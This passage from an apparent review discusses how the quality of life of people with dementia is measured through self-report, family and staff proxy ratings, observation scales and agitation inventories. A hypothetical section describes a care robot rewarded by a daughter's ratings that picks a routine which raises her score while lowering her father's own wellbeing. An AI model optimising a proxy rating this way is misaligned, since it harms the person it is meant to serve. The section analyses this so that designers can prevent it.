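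QoL-AD has stronger evidence of sensitivity to change than DEMQOL. *Telehealth Rehabilitation for Cognitive Impairment* cites a review that found good evidence of QoL-AD's sensitivity. DEMQOL's developers had not tested its sensitivity to change by 2005, and *Development of a new measure of health-related quality of life* (2007) still listed this as work to be done.

### Who gives low ratings

*Quality of Life Assessment in Older Adults with Dementia* (2021), a systematic review of 19 studies with 6,279 participants, found that depression, functional impairment and taking many medicines commonly influenced how people rated their own quality of life. Each of these links has more than one possible explanation. Depression can make someone's life worse or make them judge the same life more harshly. People who take many medicines may suffer from side effects or have more illnesses.

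Cognition seems to matter much less. Hoe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between MMSE and QoL-AD, and *Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* also reports a weak link. These findings suggest that quality of life need not fall steadily as memory fails. But people who lose insight into their condition could fail to report a real decline, and those who can no longer answer drop out of the samples.

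In *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, a study of people with dementia in care facilities, 226 residents could rate their own quality of life. Those who were restrained by staff, had fallen or were in pain gave lower ratings. Restraint may not have caused the lower ratings, because restrained residents may differ from others in many ways. But the pattern suggests that many residents can still report that something is wrong.

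### Reasons to doubt the answers

The most common objection to asking people with dementia about their wellbeing is their poor insight. How much this matters depends on the question. A man who wrongly believes that he cooks his own meals is unreliable about his abilities, but he may still report accurately whether he feels lonely.

Some evidence for this comes from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and often involves poor insight. Rensen, de Waal-Gordijn and Kessels (2025), in *Validity and Sensitivity to Change of a Self-Report Quality of Life Measure*, compared self-ratings from 115 Dutch residents with ratings by their main care workers. The ratings did not differ significantly on six of the ten subscales. Residents gave lower scores on the other four, with the largest gap on social isolation. These residents were not overlooking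 the troubles their carers could see. However, the same care workers could help them answer, which may have brought the ratings closer together. In a subgroup of 58, staff ratings improved on five subscales over about five months while self-ratings did not change. Staff may have noticed progress that residents missed, or they may have been mistaken.

People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Someone who answers "good" throughout QoL-AD scores 39, five points more than the woman at the door. DEMQOL asks about both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but this offers only partial protection. Because only five of its 28 questions are reverse-scored, a person who says "a lot" to everything scores 43, while one who says "not at all" to everything scores 97 out of 112, despite having reported no cheerfulness, confidence or enjoyment of life. The manual tells interviewers to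 avoid prompts such as "so that doesn't worry you at all?", but they also need to check the pattern of answers before trusting the total.

People's standards can change too. *Quality of Life Measures in Old Age* (Hoe, Orrell and Livingston, 2010) describes a theory in which quality of life is the gap between what people experience and what they expect. The gap narrows if life improves or expectations fall. This would explain the "disability paradox", in which people with serious health problems often rate their lives highly. As with the woman who stops trying to leave her chair, a higher rating alone cannot show whether life has improved or expectations have fallen.

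Health education sometimes aims to change patients' expectations so that a disability troubles them less. But people with dementia do not necessarily have low expectations. In focus groups held by Thorgrimsen and colleagues, they had higher hopes for their quality of life than their caregivers had for them.

Kinchin (2025), in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline*, accepts many of these difficulties but argues that they don't justify abandoning self-report. Kinchin says health economists often turn to proxies as soon as someone is diagnosed, even though the person could still answer for years. Kinchin would use a cognitive test to decide how to ask rather than whether to ask. People with mild impairment would get ordinary questionnaires, perhaps with pictures beside the answers. Later they would get shorter and simpler formats, and observation would gradually take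 over. As long as the person could still answer, proxy ratings would complement those answers.

The argument against switching at diagnosis is strong because many people with moderate and even severe dementia complete QoL-AD. There is less evidence for what to do instead. Kinchin cites computerised tests that remain reliable as cognition fluctuates, but these measure thinking, and a reliable memory score does not show that someone can report on their week. Kinchin also notes that the EQ-5D has poor retest reliability in moderate to severe dementia. Adapted formats might be more reliable, but most still need testing.

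### Good days and bad days

Questions about the past week also depend on memory. Asking only about today avoids this but makes the result depend on which day the interviewer comes.

*Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two recall periods. The EQ-HWB-9 has nine questions on health and wellbeing, including exhaustion, loneliness, sadness and control. Total scores run from 9 to 45, and higher scores are worse. The researchers recruited 74 people with dementia in Germany, each with a caregiver who lived with them or visited daily. The people with dementia had an average MMSE score of 18. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, answered about the past seven days and the other half about today. A nurse interviewed the two members of each pair separately on days 1, 7 and 14. During those two weeks, the caregiver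 also noted every day whether the person's health was better or worse than the day before.

Caregivers recorded a change in 372 of 908 diary entries (41%). The changes were almost evenly divided between better and worse, and most were slight. Only six caregivers never recorded a change. These were the caregivers' judgements, and keeping a diary may have made them look harder for changes.

People's self-rated totals also changed from one interview to the next, by an average of 2.8 points in the seven-day group and 2.9 in the same-day group. But the seven-day group's average hardly changed over the fortnight, going from 14.8 to 15.5 and then 15.0, because individual increases and decreases cancelled out.

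Neither recall period was clearly better. The median change was smaller with seven-day recall, but a few people in that group had very large changes. Among caregivers, 80% in the seven-day group and 86% in the same-day group said they had kept to the assigned period, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not ask the people with dementia, so the study cannot show whether "the past seven days" meant anything to them.

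The researchers also could not tell how much of the change in scores came from real good and bad days and how much from random variation in the answers. Interviewing people twice on the same day would help separate the two. Either way, a single score is weak evidence about someone's usual state, and a change of two or three points on this scale from one week to the next is normal.

### Choosing when and how to ask

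The simplest way to reduce random error is to repeat the interview and average the scores. Three QoL-AD interviews on different days before a change in care, and three more afterwards, would reduce the margin of error for one person from about 8 points to about 5, assuming the errors on different days are unrelated. If the woman always says "good" to be polite, more interviews will only repeat the error. They also take up her time, so it makes sense to hold them around the time of a decision rather than every week.

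Kinchin recommends a quiet room, short sessions and the hours when the person thinks most clearly. But if interviewers always see the woman at ten in the morning, they may never learn how she feels at four in the afternoon. One solution is to hold the full interview at the same good hour each time, and to ask one or two short questions about how she feels right then at the hours that cause concern. Scores from different hours should be kept separate, because otherwise a change in interview times could look like a change in her wellbeing.

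Help is legitimate when it makes the question or the choice of answers easier to understand. The interviewer can read aloud, repeat the options, provide a large-print card and let the person answer by pointing. Interviewers may clarify a question in QoL-AD but not in DEMQOL, so they should follow the manual for the instrument they are using. Supplying the answer is never legitimate, even for a daughter who is sure she knows it. It is also better if the interviewer is not someone whose work will be judged by the answers, and for the same reason it is better if a robot does not ask residents whether they like it.

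Interviewers should distinguish between people who cannot answer and people who do not want to. Someone who is tired or confused may be able to answer the missed questions at the end, or do the whole interview on another day. People are also entitled to refuse, and the DEMQOL manual tells interviewers to accept a refusal and reassure the person. Interviewers should record any unanswered question as missing, with the reason. Reports should state how many people did not answer, since a home's average could rise simply because its unhappiest residents stopped taking part.

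When a person can no longer answer, staff should not substitute a carer's rating or a score from a different scale without saying so. *The validity of the Meaning in Life in Persons with Dementia Questionnaire* used QoL-AD for 52 people who could answer and an observation scale for 71 with severe impairment. Lower scores are better on the observation scale, unlike on QoL-AD, so the two sets of scores cannot be averaged together. Kinchin suggests collecting proxy ratings while the person can still answer. Staff would then know how far a particular son's or care worker's ratings tend to differ from the person's own before they have to rely on those ratings alone.

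## Asking family or staff, and the gap from the person's own answer

The woman at the door gave herself 34 points on QoL-AD, and her care worker gave her 28. Family and staff usually give a lower score than the person does. The size of the gap depends partly on which question the interviewer asks them.

### Two questions for a proxy

An interviewer can ask a proxy, such as a relative or staff member, for an opinion ("How good is this person's life?") or for a prediction ("How would this person answer?"). A daughter may think her father's life is poor and still correctly predict that he would call it good. Researchers call the opinion the "proxy-proxy" perspective and the prediction the "proxy-patient" perspective.

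In the proxy version of QoL-AD, family or staff give their own opinion on the same 13 items the person rates, while in DEMQOL-Proxy they predict how the person would answer. DEMQOL-Proxy has 31 scored items, three more than the self-rated form, so its totals run from 31 to 124. The EQ-5D health questionnaire has one proxy version for opinions and another for predictions, and the Adult Social Care Outcome Toolkit collects both.

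*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 635 comparisons between self-ratings and proxy ratings from 96 articles. Proxies who gave their own opinion rated the person's quality of life 0.53 standard deviations lower than the person did. When proxies predicted the person's answer, the gap was 0.25. If QoL-AD scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, these gaps are about 3.2 and 1.5 points.

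Both conversions are probably too small. About two-thirds of the pooled opinion data are scores on single items, such as mood or memory. Single items are noisier than totals, so the same disagreement looks smaller in standard deviations. In the 67 studies that compared QoL-AD totals using the opinion question, the average gap was 4.2 points, so four points is the better estimate for a QoL-AD total.

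The pooled gap of 0.25 for predictions is an underestimate if the original studies used raw totals. Much of the data behind it comes from DEMQOL, whose proxy form has more items than the form for the person with dementia. Proxies' average total was therefore higher, at 94.3 against 92.2, and DEMQOL is the only instrument on which they appeared to rate quality of life higher than the person did. Dividing each average by its number of items gives 3.04 for proxies and 3.29 for people with dementia, so proxies' ratings were lower, as on the other instruments. The three studies that used the prediction question with QoL-AD found a gap of 4.3 points, no smaller than with the opinion question.

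A fairer test asks the same proxies for both their own opinion and a prediction of the person's answer. Engel and colleagues found two studies that did this. In one, by Bosboom and colleagues, people with dementia rated themselves at an average of 34.7 on the QoL-AD. Their family carers predicted an average of 32.1 but gave 29.5 as their own opinion. So about half of the 5.2-point gap between the self-ratings and the carers' opinions was a disagreement the carers knew about, and the rest was error in predicting the person's answers. The second study, which used the EQ-5D, also found that proxies' predictions were closer to the self-ratings than their own opinions were.

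### How far apart two people can be

Adding the average gap to a daughter's rating won't reliably give her father's own rating, because the gap varies widely between pairs. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* (2018) compared 1,330 pairs of ratings from eight European countries. Self-ratings averaged 33.2 and proxy ratings 29.8. For about 95% of pairs, the proxy's total was between 15.7 points below the person's own and 8.5 points above it.

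Relatives rated people living at home 4.7 points lower on average than those people rated themselves, while care-home staff rated residents only 1 point lower. But individual staff ratings ranged from about 13 points below the resident's own rating to 11 above. The six-point gap between the woman at the door and her care worker is well within that range. It is unclear from the study whether the difference between 4.7 and 1 comes from the raters or the setting, because only relatives rated people at home and only staff rated residents.

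Some proxies think the person's life is better than the person does. Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between self- and proxy-rated quality of life*, studied 174 people with dementia living at home in Germany, each paired with an informal carer. Nurses interviewed the two separately with the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In 48% of pairs, the person gave the better rating on at least one question and the worse rating on none. In 17%, the reverse was true. Another 5% agreed on every question, and in the remaining 29%, each gave the better rating on at least one question.

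Carers tended to underrate the health of people who reported few problems and to overrate the health of people who reported many. Some of this would happen even if carers were unbiased, because when a person's answers are unusually low partly by chance, a second rater's answers will usually be closer to the middle. But carers also chose the middle option, "moderate problems", about twice as often as the people they cared for did. For usual activities, 29% of carers chose it, against 13% of people with dementia. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that carers choose the middle when they are unsure. This matters most for someone who is doing badly, because a carer's moderate rating may hide how severe the person's problems are.

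Disagreement also grows as dementia advances. For the opinion question, Engel and colleagues found gaps of 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, or roughly 2, 4 and 8 QoL-AD points. The figure for severe dementia comes from only four comparisons. A correction worked out early in the illness may therefore be too small a few years later.

### Residents, relatives and staff in English care homes

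The EPIC trial, which tested Dementia Care Mapping in 50 English care homes, collected ratings from residents, staff, and relatives or friends. It recruited 726 residents, each with a staff proxy who knew them well. It also included 197 relatives and friends who visited at least once a fortnight. At the start, 377 residents answered questionnaires themselves.

*Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025) analysed the trial's EQ-5D forms from three rounds over 16 months. The answers convert to a score where 1 is full health and 0 is a state the public considers as bad as being dead.

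| Who answered | Complete forms | Mean score | "No problems" with self-care | "No problems" with usual activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 765 (35%) | 0.82 | 67% | 77% |
| Relatives and friends | 349 (77%) | 0.33 | 6% | 20% |
| Staff | 1,696 (77%) | 0.52 | 13% | 63% |

The 35% is a share of the planned interviews, not of the residents. About half of the residents answered at the start. Hussain and colleagues could not distinguish residents who were unable to answer from those who had died or whose forms were never returned.

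The 0.30 gap overstates the difference between staff ratings and self-ratings, because the 0.82 comes only from residents who could complete the form, while the 0.52 covers many who could not. On a clinical scale of dementia severity from 0 to 3, people with complete answers averaged 1.44 and those with missing answers 2.42. A second paper, *Mapping EQ-5D-5L Utilities in Dementia* (Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues, 2025), compared matched pairs of self-ratings and staff ratings, which averaged 0.80 and 0.62, a gap of 0.18. So about 40% of the 0.30 gap came from comparing different groups of residents.

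The same thing happens with QoL-AD. In *Patient‐ and proxy‐reported quality of life in advanced dementia with Lewy bodies*, Armstrong, LaBarre and colleagues (2024) collected proxy ratings for 146 Americans with a form of dementia that often causes hallucinations and stiff movement. Only 61 of them also rated themselves, averaging 34.5. Their carers' ratings averaged 30.9, while carers' ratings of the other 85 averaged 28.5. Comparing the self-ratings with all 146 proxy ratings would give a gap of 5.0 points, but the gap for the 61 people with both ratings was 3.6.

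Relatives and staff in the table again rated different residents, so the relatives' more negative ratings don't show that they take a darker view of the same person. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) pooled four studies with 1,290 participants and found almost no average difference between relatives and staff (0.06 standard deviations), though they often disagreed about individual residents. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 1,000 pairs of DEMQOL-Proxy ratings from a later survey of 86 English care homes. The median was 104 for staff and 101 for relatives, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.35. When asked to rate the resident's quality of life overall, 28% of relatives called it poor, compared with 11%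 of staff.

### What moves a proxy's rating

Proxies pay close attention to what a person can still do. *Investigation of the Factors Affecting Quality of Life in Patients* studied 73 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease who lived at home. Their own ratings of their quality of life varied with depression, sleepiness and cognition, while their carers' ratings varied with how independently the person managed daily activities. A man who needs help with his buttons may therefore get a low rating from his wife even when he is in good spirits.

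Behaviour affects proxy ratings too. In the English survey, staff and relatives both gave higher ratings to residents who were less agitated, and the link was stronger for staff. In Hoe and colleagues' small sample, scores based mainly on self-ratings hardly varied with agitation. But in the Lewy body study, carers gave lower ratings to people with more behavioural symptoms, including low mood and anxiety as well as agitation, and those people also rated themselves lower.

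The proxy's own life may also affect the rating. *Factors associated with quality of life in patients with Alzheimer’s disease* reports that carers' burden was linked to their answers on almost every QoL-AD item, especially those about relationships with family and friends. Armstrong and colleagues found that carers' own quality of life had a correlation of 0.48 with their ratings of the person, but only 0.14 with the person's self-rating, which could be chance. Nearly all of the link with carers' ratings came from the 85 pairs in which the person could not answer. In the other 61, no measure of the carer's situation was significantly related to the proxy rating, though that group may have been too small to show a link. If the pattern is real, carers' own troubles affect their ratings most when there is no self-rating to check them against.

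Vague questions may make this worse. Arons, Krabbe and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of life in dementia*, asked 175 Dutch carers to rate their own health and that of the person they cared for, three times over a year. When carers marked a point on a scale from 0 to 100, the two ratings correlated at 0.25, 0.43 and 0.20. When they answered the five specific EQ-5D questions, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.13 and were not significant.

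Staff ratings are no more detached than relatives' ratings. In one study that Robertson and colleagues reviewed, distressed staff gave residents lower ratings. Relatives of the same residents also gave lower ratings, but the link was less than half as strong. Relatives also gave lower ratings when researchers had observed more restraint. This link was much weaker for staff and could have been due to chance, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that it really was weaker. Residents who were restrained also rated their own lives lower. Staff ratings may therefore be a poor check on care that restrains residents with a fixed tray.

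Interviews with 12 staff and 12 relatives suggest why the two groups differ. Staff tended to equate a good life with good care, and one nurse told Robertson and colleagues that a low rating raised the question "is it something I'm doing?" Relatives compared the resident with the person they used to know. One son thought that staff were confusing quality of care with quality of life. All of these proxies had used DEMQOL-Proxy, on which they are meant to predict the resident's own answers, yet many explained their ratings in terms of their own views.

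### Whose answer is right?

Some researchers treat the gap as proxy bias. Arons and colleagues conclude that carers project part of their own quality of life onto the person with dementia. Their correlations support this but are modest and have other explanations. A carer and a person who live together also share money worries and sleepless nights. Armstrong and colleagues point out that caring for someone who is doing well may be easier, which would improve the carer's life too.

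Others attribute the gap to the person's poor insight. Schiffczyk, Romero and colleagues (*Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, 2010) studied 137 people and found that self-ratings did not vary with the severity of dementia, while the gap between self-ratings and proxy ratings was larger in people with lower cognitive scores. People may have stopped noticing their decline, but they may also have adapted to it, or carers may have given too much weight to lost abilities. The eight-country study, however, found no link between cognition and the gap.

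The self-care answers in EPIC are the best evidence for poor insight. Two-thirds of residents reported no problems with washing and dressing, while staff said more than half of residents could not do these things at all. The groups were not identical, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless some residents were wrong. Some may have been embarrassed, or may have meant that washing was no problem because someone always helped. These answers don't show that residents were wrong about being in pain or feeling anxious.

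A third view is that both answers can be right because the person and the proxy are answering different questions. According to qualitative research cited by Engel and colleagues, people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare the person with who they used to be. The answers about usual activities in EPIC fit this. Staff reported no problems for 63% of residents, while relatives did so for only 20%, perhaps because staff were thinking of a normal day in the home and relatives were thinking of gardening and driving. The carers in Bosboom's study also knew that their own opinion differed from the answer the person would give.

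Each reading probably explains part of the gap, in proportions that vary from one pair to the next, so nobody can tell how much of a six-point gap is bias. In the eight-country study, behaviour, daily functioning, cognition, depression, setting and the carer's burden together accounted for only 13% of the variation in the gap across all pairs, and 8% among people living at home.

### A robot trained on a daughter's ratings

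What can raise the proxy's rating matters more for a robot than whether the proxy or the person is right on average. In a hypothetical case, a man with dementia lives with his daughter, who fills in QoL-AD about him every week, and her total is the robot's reward. At first he would give himself 33 points and she gives him 29, close to the averages for home care in the eight-country study.

The robot tries two evening routines. In one, it plays videos for him in his bedroom until he falls asleep. In the other, it prompts him to help cook dinner. He enjoys helping, but his daughter has to watch the knives and dinner takes an hour longer.

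*Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* gives a rough idea of how the daughter's ratings might change with her burden and the man's symptoms. Among people living at home, the proxy's total was 0.10 points lower relative to the self-rating for each extra point of carer burden, and 0.30 points lower for each extra point of behavioural symptoms. The changes in the man's own rating, his symptoms and his daughter's burden are invented for the example.

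| | His own rating | Change in her burden | Change in the symptoms she reports | Gap | Her rating (the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33 | – | – | 4 | 29 |
| Videos in his room | 32 | −15 | −5 | 1 | 31 |
| Cooking together | 35 | +10 | 0 | 5 | 30 |

The videos shrink the gap by 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 points because her evenings are easier, and by another 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points because she sees less difficult behaviour. So her rating rises by two points even though his own falls by one. The cooking raises his rating by two points, but the extra work widens the gap by one, so hers rises by only one. A robot that maximizes her rating will choose the videos, although his own rating would be three points higher with the cooking.

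This can happen even when the daughter is honest and careful. She may think her father is better off, since he no longer shouts in the kitchen and she is less tired when she fills in the form.

The calculation shows how such a failure could arise but does not estimate how likely it is. The two coefficients come from comparing different families at one point in time, so they do not establish that easing one daughter's burden would raise her ratings. The original model also included carers' distress about symptoms, whose coefficient had the opposite sign, probably because distress overlapped with general burden. If the daughter's distress fell by five points, her rating with the videos would be 30.3 instead of 31, which is still higher than her rating with the cooking.

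An easier evening for the daughter is worth something in itself, and a rested carer may be kinder and more patient. A designer can measure that benefit with a questionnaire about her and decide openly how much it should count, but it is a mistake to record it as an improvement in her father's life.

A care home could have the same problem. If a robot kept the woman at the door in her chair every afternoon, the staff would have a calmer shift and fewer incidents. They might well rate her quality of life higher, especially if they judge it by how smoothly her care goes. Asking staff to predict her answer might help, but the interviews with DEMQOL-Proxy users suggest that many would give their own opinion anyway.

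### Choosing and combining raters

While a person can still rate their own wellbeing, that rating should come first, with proxy ratings from the same week beside it in a separate column. Anyone publishing a score should state who gave it and, if it came from a proxy, whether the proxy gave their own opinion or predicted the person's answer.

The best proxy is usually someone who sees the person often. Hussain and colleagues recommend a spouse or other informal carer for people living at home, and staff for care-home residents. They also recommend face-to-face interviews, because relatives who answered by post left more questions blank. Professionals may also be good proxies for people living at home. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that home-care nurses' ratings in Japan were closer to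 people's own answers than relatives' ratings were. In a care home, it helps to have a regular visitor give ratings as well as staff, since they notice different things.

An interviewer who wants to estimate what the person would have said should ask the proxy to predict the person's answer. Asking for the proxy's own opinion is better for finding out what a relative thinks of the person's life. Asking both questions takes longer, but it shows whether the proxy knows that their view differs from the person's.

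Raters can also divide the topics between them. For care-home residents, Hussain and colleagues would ask staff about mobility, self-care and usual activities, and the resident about pain and anxiety. For people living at home, they would also ask the person about mobility. This makes sense, because a care worker can see whether someone manages to dress but cannot feel their pain. The statistical support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers favoured staff partly on the grounds that staff ratings followed changes in symptom scores, and staff had helped supply some of those scores.

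In EPIC, the score combined this way averaged 0.61, slightly below the staff's 0.62 and far below the residents' 0.80, so it was not a compromise between the two. Hussain and colleagues also built models to fill in answers when only one rater is available, but these did poorly in severe dementia. For self-care, the model predicted that 34% of residents would be in the worst category, while staff had put 53% there. The separate ratings should always appear beside a combined score, because a rise in the staff's rating could hide a fall in the resident's.

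Once a person with dementia can no longer answer, the same proxy should keep answering the same question. A change in that proxy's ratings is more informative than their level, but only if the proxy's circumstances have stayed much the same. The interviewer should therefore record the proxy's burden at each interview.

A robot's reward should not depend solely on ratings from a carer whose work the robot makes easier. If those ratings rise while the carer's burden falls, the next step is to ask the person with dementia or, if they cannot answer, a regular visitor or outside nurse whose day the robot does not change. Unless one of them also reports an improvement, the robot should get credit only for helping the carer.

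## Watching behaviour: observation scales, agitation counts and sensors

Some people with dementia can no longer answer a questionnaire, and the relatives and staff who answer for them often disagree. Observation scales record things an onlooker can see or hear, such as smiling, crying or walking up and down. This leaves less room for opinion, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to record and whether each one counts as a good or bad sign. The woman who goes to the door at four o'clock would score well on some of these scales and badly on others.

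### Scales for people who cannot answer

Care staff use QUALIDEM to rate a resident's behaviour over the past week. It has 37 short statements, such as "is cheerful" or "refuses food", and the care worker marks how often each one was true, from never to often. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, and higher scores are better. In *Increased masticatory activity and quality of life in elderly persons with dementia*, a study of chewing, a resident who often smiles gets 3 points for that answer, and one who often refuses food gets 0.

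The statements form nine subscales, each with its own score. In *Mood and behavioral problems are important predictors of quality of life*, the largest is care relationship (0–21 points), followed by positive affect and social relations (0–18 each) and feeling at home (0–12). Negative affect, restless tense behaviour, positive self-image and social isolation are each scored from 0 to 9. The smallest subscale, having something to do, has two statements and is scored from 0 to 6.

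Residents earn points for pleasure under positive affect, and for some initiative, such as taking care of others, under social relations. Care relationship covers conflicts with staff, criticism of the daily routine and whether the resident accepts help. If the woman at the door pushes an aide's hand away and complains that nobody lets her cook, she loses points, although Kitwood and colleagues counted the assertion of desire as a sign of wellbeing. A low score may mean that she gets on badly with the staff, which could matter a great deal to her, but the score would also rise if she stopped objecting.

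For people with severe dementia, staff rate only 18 statements in six subscales. These subscales leave out having something to do, feeling at home and positive self-image, according to *Quality of life ratings in dementia care*. The chewing study used only four subscales, with a maximum score of 57. Positive affect accounts for 18 of those points, so a resident who never seemed to enjoy anything could still score 39.

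Both of these studies added the subscale scores together, although *The implementation of the serial trial intervention for pain and challenging behaviour*, a trial protocol, rules out a total score for QUALIDEM. The subscales themselves are also open to question. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents’ quality of life* (Towers, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested the English version on 748 care-home residents. Staff left few questions blank, but their answers fell into six groups instead of the expected nine, and the items in two of those groups did not fit together well. Raters using the German versions agree only weakly with each other, so a change of rater could look like a change in the resident.

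QUALID (Quality of Life in Late-Stage Dementia) has only 11 items. A care worker or relative rates how often they noticed each one in the past week, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rater needs at least 30 hours of contact with the person, according to *Latest Trends in Outcome Measures in Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment Trials*. *Care staff and family member perspectives on quality of life* (Clare, Quinn and colleagues, 2014) lists five favourable items: smiling, enjoying food, enjoying touch, enjoying contact with others, and appearing calm and comfortable. The six unfavourable items are looking sad, crying, a facial expression of discomfort, physical discomfort, utterances that suggest discomfort, and being irritable and aggressive. Totals range from 11 to 55, and lower scores are better, unlike on QUALIDEM.

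Four of the items concern pleasure or engagement, and none records whether the resident starts anything herself. Suppose a resident always looks calm, never shows distress and enjoys her food, but never smiles or takes pleasure in touch or company. She scores 1, the best rating, on eight items and 5, the worst, on three, for a total of 23. Another resident scores 1 on all four pleasure items but 3 on the other seven, because she has some bad hours most days. Her total is 4 + 21 = 25, which is worse than the first resident's.

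Clare and colleagues collected staff ratings for 105 residents in North Wales who had little or no speech. The average total was 22, so neither of these imaginary residents would stand out. The item "appears calm and comfortable" correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale, at 0.54. The correlations for smiling, enjoying touch and enjoying company were between 0.12 and 0.19. A good total therefore shows mainly that staff saw little distress.

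Researchers also observed the same residents for 12 separate minutes and recorded their positive responses to what was around them. These observations had almost no relation to the staff's QUALID totals (−0.04). Twelve minutes is a small sample of a week, but some link should have appeared if QUALID measured pleasure well. The totals depended more on who did the rating. Care workers whose first language was not English or Welsh gave totals almost six points worse than their colleagues, close to the standard deviation for the whole group.

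Dementia Care Mapping relies on a trained observer instead of a care worker's memory. The observer, called a mapper, sits in a shared room and records two codes for each resident every five minutes. The first code sorts the resident's behaviour into one of 23 categories. The second rates mood and engagement at −5, −3, −1, +1, +3 or +5.

Roberts, Curran and colleagues (2010), in *A Pilot Study of the Impact of NHS Patient Transportation*, list all the categories. Most describe things a person does, such as talking, exercising, reminiscing, doing work-like tasks or moving about independently, and these count as having high potential for wellbeing. Passive watching counts as having moderate potential. The low-potential categories cover residents who are withdrawn, keep up repetitive self-stimulation, or try to communicate and get no response. Mappers also note when staff support or undermine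 someone's personhood.

Much of this detail disappears if a researcher reports only the average mood and engagement value. Say the woman sits from four until five, alert but showing no particular mood. All 12 of her values are +1, and so is the average. The next day she spends 20 minutes at the locked door, clearly upset, and 40 minutes peeling potatoes, clearly content. Four of her values are −3 and eight are +3, so the average is again +1. The behaviour codes for the two afternoons still differ, because she only watches passively on the first and does some work on the second.

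| Scale | Observer and period | Scoring | Credit for pleasure and engagement | Credit for initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUALIDEM | Care worker, past week | 37 items, 0–3 each, in nine subscales; higher is better | Positive affect and social relations | A little, and less in the version for severe dementia |
| QUALID | Care worker or relative, past week | 11 items, 1–5 each; lower is better | Four items | None |
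| Dementia Care Mapping | Trained mapper, every five minutes | Behaviour code and a value from −5 to +5 | In every five-minute period | Codes for self-care, work and independent movement |

Mapping takes a lot of time. In *Nursing home care for people with dementia and residents' quality of life*, one mapper watches six residents for two three-hour periods, which yields 72 pairs of codes for each resident. Mappers on research projects must first reach 80% agreement with other mappers. Because mappers work in shared rooms, they see little of how staff wash and dress residents.

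Observation can also change the care. Twice during one ambulance journey that Roberts and colleagues studied, nobody spoke to an anxious passenger until the mapper intervened. The method was originally meant to help staff improve by giving them feedback. *A personhood and citizenship training workshop for care home staff* explains that this is why trials have rarely used it solely as an outcome measure.

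### Counting agitation

The Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI) has no items on pleasure. It lists 29 behaviours, including hitting, screaming, pacing, complaining, hoarding and general restlessness. An interviewer usually spends about 20 minutes asking a carer how often each one occurred in the past two weeks. Cohen-Mansfield (1991), in *Instruction Manual for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)*, gives seven possible ratings:

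| Rating | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | Less than once a week |
| 3 | One or two times a week |
| 4 | Several times a week |
| 5 | One or two times a day |
| 6 | Several times a day |
| 7 | Several times every hour |

The 29 ratings add up to a total between 29 and 203. *Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia* gives a total above 45 as the usual threshold for clinically significant agitation.

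Here is an invented week for the woman at the door. The week before was much the same, so the ratings also apply to the full fortnight.

| What she did | CMAI item | How often | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked over and over when the children would be home | Repetitive sentences or questions | Several times a day | 6 |
| Walked back and forth between her chair and the door | Pacing and aimless wandering | Once a day | 5 |
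| Pushed away an aide's hand during washing | Pushing | Twice in the week | 3 |
| Nothing on the other 26 items | – | Never | 26 |
| **Total** | | | **40** |

Each of these ratings involves a judgement that the total doesn't show. The pacing item excludes normal purposeful walking, and she does have a purpose, although it rests on a mistake about the year. The pushing item requires a forceful shove, and an aide might remember a light push as forceful. But once a behaviour fits an item, the reason for it doesn't affect the score. Cohen-Mansfield tells interviewers not to accept explanations, and even a complaint that may be justified is counted.

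The home's actions also affect the total. If staff keep the front door locked, she might try to get out once a day (5 instead of 1) and shout at the door several times a week (4 instead of 1). Her total would then be 47, above the threshold. If a care worker opened the door and walked with her, she would have no reason to shout, and the total would be 44. If staff kept her behind the fixed tray, she could not pace or reach the door, and her total would fall to 36. Some versions of the CMAI have a separate code for behaviour that "would occur if not prevented". If the care worker used that code, the record would show the effect of the tray.

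Equal changes in the score can also represent very different changes in behaviour. If a man goes from screaming several times an hour to several times a day, he may scream only a tenth as often, but his total falls by one point. If the woman used to push an aide's hand away twice a week and no longer does, her total falls by two points.

Cohen-Mansfield advises against using the total score, because some of these behaviours may need discouraging while others need accommodating. The manual suggests scoring aggressive, physically non-aggressive and verbal behaviour separately. By its criteria, the woman counts as verbally agitated and physically restless but not as aggressive. This grouping is itself uncertain. *A Confirmatory and an Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* (Cesana, Poptsi and colleagues, 2023) found that it fitted the ratings of 505 European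 patients poorly. Many researchers still use the total. *Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia*, for example, uses both the total and the separate scores.

Reported agreement between raters was around 90% in three nursing-home units. But Cohen-Mansfield counted ratings one point apart as agreement, so if one rater recorded a behaviour as happening once or twice a day and another recorded it as happening several times a day, they would still count as agreeing.

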